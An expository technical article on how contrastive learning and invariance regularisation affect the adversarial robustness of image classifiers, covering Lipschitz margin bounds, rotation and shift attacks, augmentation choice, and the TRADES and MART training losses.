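# Contrastive learning and invariance regularisation as tools for robust neural networks

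## What these training objectives try to achieve

Contrastive learning and invariance regularisation both train a neural network to keep its internal representation of an input nearly the same when the input changes in ways that do not matter. For example, the representation of a cat photograph should hardly change if the photograph is cropped slightly tighter or given a warmer colour balance. Contrastive learning can use unlabelled images, while invariance regularisation usually adds a term to ordinary training with labels. Researchers who study deliberate tampering with inputs took an interest in these methods because a stable representation seemed likely to help. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attributed part of the fragility of neural networks to small input changes that cause large changes in the representation. How much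 these methods help depends on which changes the training covers and where the classifier switches from one answer to another.

### Classifiers, boundaries and attacks

An image classifier consists of an encoder and a decision rule. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the representation. The decision rule, often a single linear layer, turns the representation into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the set of points in that space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. There is a corresponding boundary in representation space. An image's margin is its distance to the boundary, which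 is a different quantity in input space than in representation space.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) allows the attacker to use any valid image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice limits the change to each colour value separately, often to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Other work limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses.

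Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation over an inner maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\ell$ the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The inner maximisation attacks the current network by finding the permitted change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. The inner step usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in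 the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the permitted limit.

PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and gives no guarantee of robustness. Testing has the same problem, since a badly tuned PGD can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks that needs no tuning for each new model.

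Even so, adversarial training is the leading method. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Brau and colleagues put the current best at 74%, for a model that trained on 300 million generated images and used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The two figures come from different attacks, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress. The scaling law behind the 74% result levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about $10^{30}$ operations. Adversarial training needs so much computation partly because every training step must first run an attack. Drawing a random crop takes almost no computation, which is one reason to hope that training on random changes could provide some of the same robustness.

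### Two ways to misplace a boundary

The adversarial training objective holds the label $y$ fixed for every change within the perturbation budget, which is correct only if no such change alters what the picture shows. A fuller requirement, called boundary integrity, is that the decision boundary should lie where the true label changes, so that the classifier is neither too sensitive nor too insensitive to changes in the picture.

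When a classifier's decision boundary runs too close to an image, a sensitivity-based adversarial example is possible. For instance, changing the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice can change the classifier's answer to "dog". A boundary that runs too far away allows an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the true label changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while an over-invariant classifier still labels it 3. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change that preserves the true label, as a small shift of the object usually does, a nuisance perturbation, and a change that alters the label a semantic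 perturbation.

A training budget measured in pixel distance does not cleanly separate nuisance changes from semantic ones. Tramèr and colleagues consider, for each image, the size $\varepsilon^*$ of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable member of another class. If the budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, it includes some image whose true label has changed, and training teaches the network to give that image the old label. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, training leaves out harmless changes that are large in pixel terms, such as a shift of the whole picture, and the network may still fail on them. A single radius would work only if pixel distance ranked changes the way people do, with every label-preserving change closer than every label-altering one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task,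 because a nearest-neighbour rule using it would classify everything correctly. They also found digit classifiers that, after being trained to ignore small harmless changes, had become more likely to keep the old label when the true class changed.

A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image is useless, even though no attacker can change its answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, acknowledge that their robust training method would tend towards such a classifier if the user demanded an extremely large safe radius. Any method that rewards stability therefore also needs something to keep the classes apart.

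### What the losses reward

In contrastive learning, the training program makes two random views of an image, for instance two crops with different colour shifts. It then adjusts the encoder so that the representations of the two views move closer together and the representations of other images move away. If the loss only pulled views together, the encoder could achieve perfect agreement by mapping every image to the same point. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) splits the loss into an alignment part, which measures the distance between the representations of the two views, and a second part that prevents this collapse.

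Invariance regularisation adds a penalty to an ordinary classification loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's outputs, or its representations, for an image and a changed copy of it. The classification loss uses the labels to keep classes apart, as long as the penalty is not weighted so heavily that it overwhelms this loss. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), the changes are small rotations and shifts.

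Neither objective includes a term for the distance in pixel space between an image and the decision boundary. Contrastive pre-training without labels has no decision boundary, because the classes and decision rule are added later. It can produce a representation space in which similar inputs form clusters with gaps between them, but a wide gap does not guarantee that an image is far from the eventual decision boundary in pixel space.

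### Why wide gaps between classes are not enough

Suppose the representation of an image lies a distance $m$ from the boundary in representation space. Suppose also that the encoder $f$ moves a representation by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input. Mathematicians call such an $L$ a Lipschitz constant. For any input change $\delta$,

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\;\le\;L\,\|\delta\|.$$

If $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than $m/L$, the right-hand side is smaller than $m$, so the representation moves less than its distance to the boundary. It therefore stays on the same side, and the answer is unchanged. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove this as a general theorem for an encoder followed by any decision rule in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Their theorem needs the bound $L$ to hold only in the neighbourhood of the image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*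 (2026), a review, gives a related result for whole networks under various measures of distance.

As an illustration with invented numbers, an encoder with a margin of $m = 0.4$ in representation space and a Lipschitz constant of $L = 20$ has a guaranteed input radius of 0.4/20 = 0.02. A second encoder spreads the classes further apart, with $m = 0.6$, but also stretches the input more, with $L = 60$. Its guaranteed radius is 0.6/60 = 0.01, half that of the first encoder, even though its margin is 50% larger.

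Multiplying every representation by ten would raise both the separation between classes, $m$, and the steepness of the encoder, $L$, tenfold without improving robustness, so only the ratio $m/L$ matters. Many contrastive methods prevent this rescaling by placing all representations on a sphere of radius 1, where no two can be more than 2 apart. This does not limit the encoder's steepness, so the encoder can still separate two classes widely by changing very fast between them.

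With a linear decision rule, $m$ is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the winning score's lead divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Dividing $m$ by $L$ gives the version that Tsuzuku and colleagues state for networks with a linear last layer. A large lead in the scores therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to pixel changes, since the guarantee also depends on both divisors.

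Brau and colleagues give an example of how much dividing the lead by the Lipschitz constant $L$ can matter. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network gave the winning class a lead of 10.2, but an input change of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 of them, each value changes by about a third of one brightness level. A network whose design limits $L$ to 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Their formula divides the lead by $L\sqrt{2}$, because one score can fall while another rises, so this radius corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

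The bound understates how large an attack a network can withstand, often by a lot. Exact values of $L$ cannot be computed for large networks, and the computable values tend to be far too high. For an ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed constant was about 40 times the true global one. A further factor of 1.13 separated the global constant from the local one around each image, and a factor of 1.82 separated the local one from the smallest attack they could find. The encoder with the 0.01 guarantee might therefore withstand larger attacks than the other encoder, but its wider gap is not evidence that it does.

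In some models, a small lead in the scores does indicate that an image is easy to attack. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports correlations of up to 0.86 between this lead and the input-space margin among robustly trained classifiers. Limiting $L$ does not produce this agreement by itself, because a cap on stretching still allows the encoder to stretch much more around one image than around another.

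### Random changes and the worst change

A low contrastive loss means that views of the same image land close together on average over random draws. The encoder may still turn some small changes in the image into large changes in its output. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier is right at 999 of 1,000 possible rotation angles. Its accuracy on random angles is 99.9%, but an attacker who can choose the angle will succeed every time by picking the remaining one.

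Zhao and colleagues prove this with a very small model. Each data point has two coordinates, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The augmentation multiplies the second coordinate by a random number from a normal distribution, which leaves the label unchanged. They show that some representations have an arbitrarily low alignment loss, yet their error rates still differ by a fixed amount between two values of the multiplier. This can happen because the loss averages over multipliers, so close agreement on common values can offset large disagreement on rare ones.

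For changes to individual pixels, the gap between random noise and the best attack comes from geometry. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any one chosen line, including the line that leads straight to the boundary. Random noise must therefore be much longer than the best attack before it changes the answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that where the boundary is not too curved, the necessary noise is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. If the 56-layer network met the curvature condition, random noise would need a length of nearly 4 to change the answer, compared with 0.07 for a chosen change. If an attacker can search within the space spanned by $k$ random directions, the factor falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$. Plots in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*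 (2020) also show the boundary far from the image in a slice through input space along two random directions, but close to it in slices along other directions.

Random sampling can still help. Khan and colleagues trained their encoders by adding random noise to the training images and penalising any stretching above a chosen $L$. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their best combination kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. They call this robustness empirical because noise samples cannot show that the limit $L$ holds in unsampled directions.

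Experiments find a gap between average and worst-case accuracy even for rotations and shifts, which have so few dimensions that the $\sqrt{d}$ argument gives little reason to expect one. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), training on random rotations and shifts improves a model's accuracy on random ones but does not significantly improve it on the worst ones. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) reports that, after training with random rotations, worst-case accuracy was still about 30 percentage points below average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs. The gap was much smaller on skin-lesion images, which have no natural upright orientation.

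Zhao and colleagues replace the average distance between views in the loss with the distance between the two views that lie furthest apart. This addresses the worst case within a chosen set of transformations. They wanted encoders that cope with new kinds of data, and the crops and colour changes in an ordinary augmentation set do not include pixel changes computed to fool the model.

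## Choosing the changes a model should ignore

A contrastive loss does not check whether a change to an input preserves its meaning, so the designer must decide which changes a classifier should ignore. The right choice depends on the task. Turning a close-up of a skin lesion by 90 degrees does not alter the diagnosis, but turning a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. A program that works out which way up to display a photograph cannot ignore rotation at all, because rotation is what it has to detect. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives slight rotations and shifts as examples of suitable views for a handwritten digit, and warns that augmentations have to preserve the meaning of the concepts a model should learn.

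### Small rotations and shifts fool ordinary classifiers

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each test image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size (3 pixels for CIFAR-10). The attacker tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and succeeded if any combination produced a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

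An attacker can do most of this damage without knowing anything about the network. A single random combination lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61%, and the worst of ten random combinations lowered it to 20%. Lost corners do not explain the failures, because the full search still lowered accuracy to 7% when the experimenters added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame.

Gradient-based attacks, the usual tool for pixel changes, did much worse and left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 63%. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, so an attack that climbs from a random start often stops on a low one. A test of spatial robustness should therefore search a grid, which is feasible because a rotation with a shift has only three parameters.

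Adversarial training on pixel changes did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts. A network trained that way had a worst-case accuracy of 6% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on MNIST, compared with 26% for an ordinary network on MNIST. Training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10 but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 76% to 66%. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by drawing ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-ten training reached 69% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet and kept clean accuracy on ImageNet at 76%, but it took about six times as long.

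### Transformation sets and the no-trade-off theorem

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, ask whether improving spatial robustness must reduce clean accuracy. They define a transformation set $G^z$ as the images in the data distribution that are small rotations or shifts of one underlying image $z$. They limit the sets to small transformations because some large ones produce images that rarely occur in photographs, such as an upside-down tower, and because a large enough rotation can mislead people too. Under their assumptions, every image belongs to exactly one set.

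A classifier $f$ is invariant if it gives the same output for every image in a set. The robust loss takes the worst member of each set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\Big[\sup_{x'\in G^X}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big]$$

In the regularised loss, the invariance penalty depends on the largest disagreement within the set:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\Big[\ell(f(X),Y)+\lambda\sup_{x'\in G^X}h\big(f(X),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

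Here $h$ measures how much two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For $h$, Yang and colleagues use either the squared distance between the two lists of scores or the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A second version of the method adds the same penalty to the robust loss.

Their first theorem justifies the penalty by showing that, if the available classifiers include all the invariant ones, every classifier that minimises the robust loss is invariant. Suppose a classifier gives a cat photograph a 90% chance of being a cat when upright and 60% when tilted. The robust loss depends only on the 60%, so raising it to 90% lowers the loss. The theorem also shows that minimising the ordinary loss among invariant classifiers minimises the robust loss.

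The second theorem concerns clean accuracy and requires the label to have the same distribution for every image in a set. The tilt of a picture then gives no further information about its class, so the best prediction for one member of the set is the best for all. A classifier can therefore give the whole set one answer without losing accuracy, and the minimiser of the robust loss also minimises the ordinary loss. A set that contained both a 6 and its upside-down copy would break the condition, and an invariant classifier would have to be wrong about one of them. When the condition holds and the data also cover every member of each set, every minimiser of the ordinary loss must be invariant (given a mild assumption about the loss), so invariance should help clean accuracy.

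Earlier researchers constructed examples in which a robust classifier must have lower clean accuracy, but those examples involved pixel changes. The regions of permitted pixel changes around two images can overlap, so a single altered image may belong to both regions even when the labels differ. Transformation sets are defined so that no altered image can belong to the sets of two images with different labels.

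### What the penalty achieved

Both theorems assume unlimited data and the best classifier in the family, neither of which is available in real training. Yang and colleagues therefore trained 32-layer residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of digits in natural photographs. They used the same limits and 775-point grid as Engstrom and colleagues. A finer grid of 7,500 points reduced accuracy only slightly further. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row shows the equivariant network, which has symmetries built into its architecture.

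| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN worst case | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 18.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random, with KL penalty | 96.2 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst of ten | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of ten, with KL penalty | 96.1 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Equivariant network, random rotations | 95.1 | 84.9 | 93.1 | 71.6 |

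Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-ten training cut worst-case errors by 22% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. With the penalty, random augmentation, which takes less compute, performed about as well as worst-of-ten training without it. Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, which makes the penalised methods look slightly better than they are, but these methods did better across a wide range of $\lambda$ values.

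Clean accuracy rose on SVHN, where digits appear at various angles, and fell by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary training. Most objects in CIFAR-10 are upright, so training on tilted copies may use some of the network's capacity on images that are rare in the clean test. A small loss in a finite network does not refute a theorem about unlimited data, but designers cannot assume that training for robustness will preserve clean accuracy.

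### Building the symmetry into the network

A designer can also build the symmetry into the architecture. A layer is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. If a later layer averages over all positions and orientations, the final scores do not depend on the rotation. Ordinary convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the image, handle shifts in roughly this way.

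The equivariant network in the table has built-in symmetry for shifts, mirror images and turns of 90 degrees. With ordinary augmentation, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 17%, perhaps because its built-in turns don't include tilts of 30 degrees or less. Random rotations in training raised this to 72%, about the same as an ordinary network trained on random transformations with a penalty. Two other specialised architectures had worst-case accuracies of 13% and 37% on SVHN, which rose to 84% and 79% with random rotations.

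Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found a clearer benefit over a narrower range of rotations, up to 10 degrees. Rotation attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 78% of the time against an ordinary 44-layer network and 52% against an equivariant one with the same number of parameters. Results varied with the design. On MNIST, combined rotations and shifts succeeded 20.5% of the time against a network designed for arbitrary angles, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary one. Two standard pixel attacks fooled nearly all the networks completely, so equivariance gave no significant protection against them.

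Another approach is to undo the change before classifying. Yang and colleagues trained one network to estimate the rotation and shift and a second to classify the corrected image. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 43 to 45% when they corrected the altered image itself, because each transformation can push part of the picture out of the frame. It was 83 to 84% when they instead subtracted the estimate from the attacker's true settings and transformed the original image once by the difference, but a real defender has neither the settings nor the original.

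### The price in pixel-space margin

Invariance can also make pixel attacks easier. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* with two images, one for each class. One image is a white dot on a grey background, and the other is a black dot in the same place. With grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, the images are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart. Singla and colleagues call this distance the margin. A linear classifier can place its boundary halfway between the images, at a distance of 1 from each.

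Now suppose the classifier must give the same answer for every circular shift, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the $d$ pixel values, and $w$ can have length 1 without loss of generality. Writing $x^s$ for the image shifted by $s$ places, the average of the weighted sum over all shifts is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w\cdot x^s=\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

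The first factor is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when all the weights are equal. The second factor is $1/\sqrt d$ for the white dot and $-1/\sqrt d$ for the black dot. The gap between the closest shifted copies cannot exceed the gap between the two averages, so the margin falls from 2 to at most $2/\sqrt d$, which equal weights achieve. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, $d=784$ and the margin is 2/28, or about 0.07.

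With equal weights, the classifier uses only the picture's overall brightness, which one dot barely affects. Subtracting 1/784 from every pixel of the white-dot image, about a sixth of one brightness level, brings the total to zero and puts the image on the decision boundary. This change has a length of about 0.036, while the classifier without the invariance requirement could withstand any change shorter than 1.

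Here the neural networks learn a linear boundary, although they could learn a nonlinear one. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with averaging over all positions learns the narrow boundary from these two images. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, learns the wide one. Attacks on trained networks of ordinary size agreed with the theory: fooling the fully connected network took a change of length close to 1, while fooling the convolutional network took one of about $1/\sqrt d$.

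Shift invariance alone does not force the margin down this far. One fully shift-invariant rule compares an image with every shifted copy of both examples and picks the class of the nearest copy. Because a white dot and a black dot in different places are still $\sqrt2$ apart, no change shorter than about 0.7 can alter this rule's answer on either example. The rest of the loss comes from relying on average brightness. An abstract from Caltech's *Mathematics & Machine Learning Seminar* similarly argues that the usual pooling steps in convolutional and equivariant networks are "excessively invariant" and leave these networks open to attack. The speaker proposes other ways to obtain the invariance.

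### Evidence from real datasets

Singla and colleagues compared fully connected and shift-invariant convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more accurate under PGD, especially with large budgets. The most controlled experiment used a single convolutional layer on MNIST and varied only the padding around the image. With no padding, the layer is equivalent to a fully connected one, and the network gave a shifted image the same label 18% of the time. With the most padding, it did so 98% of the time but was less robust to pixel attacks.

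On SVHN, residual networks had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was less shift-invariant than residual networks and lost accuracy more slowly as attacks got stronger. These architectures differ in many other ways, so the results on larger datasets are only suggestive. The padding experiment is better evidence, though it covers one small network on an easy dataset.

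A synthetic dataset gave the opposite result. One class consisted of sine and cosine waves with odd frequencies, and the other of those with even frequencies. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so shifting adds no new directions to the class. With 50 examples per class, the average successful attack had a length of 0.27 against the convolutional network and 0.13 against the fully connected one. When the examples were random vectors at right angles to one another, whose shifted copies spread out in all directions, the lengths were 0.03 and 0.11. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies narrow the gap between the classes.

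Training on rotations can also make a network less robust to pixel attacks. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) found that this robustness fell as they trained ordinary and equivariant convolutional networks on larger rotations. They also found that adversarial training with larger pixel budgets reduced spatial robustness. Engstrom and colleagues' results only partly agree. Their pixel-trained network was far less spatially robust than the ordinary one on MNIST but slightly more robust on CIFAR-10.

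*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a trade-off between robustness to small pixel noise and robustness to shifts in a simple two-class problem. One pixel carries a strong signal about the class, and many others carry weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel can tolerate small pixel noise, but shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move that pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions is safe from the shifts, but it has to rely on the weak signals, which a small coordinated change can overturn.

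It is not yet known how far real networks must accept this trade-off. Kamath and colleagues propose training on gradually harder changes of both kinds to improve both types of robustness at once.

These results are consistent with the no-trade-off theorem. In the two-dot example, every shifted copy of an image keeps its label, so the theorem's condition holds. The invariant classifier labels both original images and all their shifted copies correctly, so its clean and spatial accuracy do not suffer. Only the distance to the boundary under pixel changes shrinks, and the theorem does not cover that distance. Both patterns appear on SVHN, where the invariance penalty improved clean and spatial accuracy, while the more shift-invariant architectures did worse under strong pixel attacks. Measuring only clean and spatial accuracy will therefore miss the loss of robustness to pixel changes.

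### Augmentations that erase what a task needs

When a classifier has one task, the designer can check each augmentation against the task's labels. Choosing augmentations for contrastive pre-training is harder because the labels come later and one encoder may serve many tasks. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how much information an augmentation removes. They pre-trained encoders on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a widely used contrastive method, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen representations.

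Adding rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees to the augmentations reduced accuracy at identifying an image's rotation from 61% to 43%, where guessing would give 25%. Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Giving both views of an image the same rotation did not solve the problem, as accuracy was 45.5% for rotation and 78.1% for objects.

Standard contrastive learning uses colour changes to train the encoder to give a red flower and its yellow-tinted copy the same representation. This is harmless for telling flowers from cars but can hurt when colour separates two species. Xiao and colleagues report that colour invariance generally helps with broad animal classes and hurts with many kinds of flower and bird. Rotation invariance can help with some flowers, which look much the same at any angle.

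Leave-one-out contrastive learning attaches several output spaces to one shared encoder. In the first space, all views of an image count as matches. Each of the other spaces is sensitive to a single augmentation. In the colour space, for example, two views of an image match only if they have the same colour change, so the encoder has to retain colour information to do well there. The first space still trains the encoder for invariance.

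With separate spaces for colour and rotation, the shared representation reached 44.0% accuracy on a dataset of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for standard MoCo. On flowers with ten labelled examples per category, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.8%. Keeping more information did not help every task, since accuracy on the original 100 ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

In a second comparison, adding only colour-sensitive features to fully invariant ones raised species accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9% and flower accuracy from 77.6% to 79.5%. However, rotation-sensitive and texture-sensitive features improved flower accuracy by at least as much, and any addition makes the representation larger. The fully invariant features therefore lacked something useful for classifying flowers, but the flower results do not show that it was colour specifically.

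The choice of augmentation can also improve one kind of robustness and reduce another on the same task. With the leave-one-out method, adding rotations raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on objects photographed from unusual viewpoints, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. Randomising texture instead of adding rotations raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 51.3% but barely changed it for unusual viewpoints.

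### A procedure for choosing

1. List the changes that preserve the label for this task, with a range for each. The range can be a full turn, as for the skin lesions in *Training or Architecture?*, or only a few degrees. Yang and colleagues suggest finding the range by experiment, for example by measuring the angles over which people take about the same time to label an image correctly.

2. Convert that range into a search range for training. Suppose an object appears at tilts between −15 and +15 degrees. An image at one end must turn 30 degrees to reach the other end, and the program does not know where in the range a given image lies, so it has to search from −30 to +30. This also produces tilts of up to 45 degrees, and someone should check that the labels still hold there.

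3. For an encoder with several uses, compare the list with every task. If the tasks disagree about an augmentation, leave it out or give it a separate output space. If the later tasks are unknown, train a linear classifier on the frozen representation to predict which augmentation the program applied. Low accuracy is a warning that a task which depends on that information may fail.

4. Add one invariance at a time, and measure clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy on a grid and accuracy under a pixel attack before and after. Singla and colleagues recommend reducing invariances that good performance does not require. The tests should also combine spatial and pixel changes, because Engstrom and colleagues found that the losses from the two roughly add up.

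## Adding an invariance penalty to supervised training

A designer can also adapt the invariance penalty used for rotations and shifts to defend against pixel attacks, by searching for the worst copy of each image within the perturbation budget. The no-trade-off theorem does not cover pixel changes, and in practice penalties against them have often lowered clean accuracy. Much of the later work tries to recover that lost accuracy.

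The designer has to decide whether to compare outputs or internal representations, how to measure the difference, which layers to include, and how heavily to weight the penalty against the classification loss. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per colour value.

### TRADES and the error it targets

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, the best-known penalty of this kind. They start from the robust error, the share of images on which an attacker within the budget can get a wrong answer. It is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted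 change to push them across.

In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with TRADES and measured 81.3% clean accuracy and 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. This corresponds to a natural error of 18.8% and a boundary error of 32.7%, which add up to a robust error of 51.5%.

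The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

$p(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image, and $p(x')$ is the list for an attacked copy. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. KL is the same divergence as in the penalty for rotations and shifts. The weight $\beta$ sets how much agreement between the two lists counts relative to accuracy on clean images.

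The attack inside the loss also differs from the one in ordinary adversarial training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a few projected gradient steps on the divergence itself to search for the input change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, whatever the label is. Because the penalty needs no label, the paper also applies it to unlabelled images, with the predictions of a separately trained standard classifier as the target.

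### When a strong penalty favours an uninformative network

Suppose there are two classes, $\beta$ is 6, and a network gives the right class a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.5 on the attacked copy. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.8\approx0.22$. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.193,$$

and multiplying it by 6 gives 1.16, so the total loss is about 1.38. A network that outputs 0.5 for every image has no divergence at all, and its total loss is $-\ln 0.5\approx0.69$. Its output carries no information about the image, yet its loss is half as large. Ordinary adversarial training would give both networks a loss of 0.69 on this image, because it depends only on the attacked prediction.

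The result depends on the weight $\beta$ and the strength of the attack. With $\beta$ below about 2.4, the informative network has the lower loss. It also has the lower loss, 0.38, with $\beta=6$ if the attack only lowers its prediction from 0.8 to 0.7. A real network can behave differently on different images, so a strong penalty will probably lower its confidence on the images where it is not robust, and some of those will be misclassified even without an attack.

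A weight of 6 is realistic. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried a range of weights in *Robust Alignment* and found that TRADES reached its highest robust accuracy at about 6 to 8, so real networks learn something useful under a penalty this strong.

Other distances have their own uninformative solutions. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between raw class scores, and Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, note that shrinking every score to zero would be enough to minimise that term. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two representations, so shrinking them does not reduce it, but an encoder can still reach a distance of zero by pointing all representations in the same direction.

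### How MART changes the loss

MART, a successor to TRADES, changes both terms of the loss. Its classification term uses the attacked image instead of the clean one, and adds a second logarithm that grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. Its penalty is the TRADES divergence multiplied by $1-p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. This weight is near zero for images the network classifies correctly with high confidence, and near one for images it gets badly wrong.

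In the two-class example, MART multiplies the informative network's penalty by 0.2, which reduces it from 1.16 to 0.23. The classification term is 1.39 for both networks, so the total loss is 1.62 for the informative network and 1.39 for the uninformative one. The uninformative network still has the lower loss, as with TRADES, but the difference shrinks from 0.69 to 0.23.

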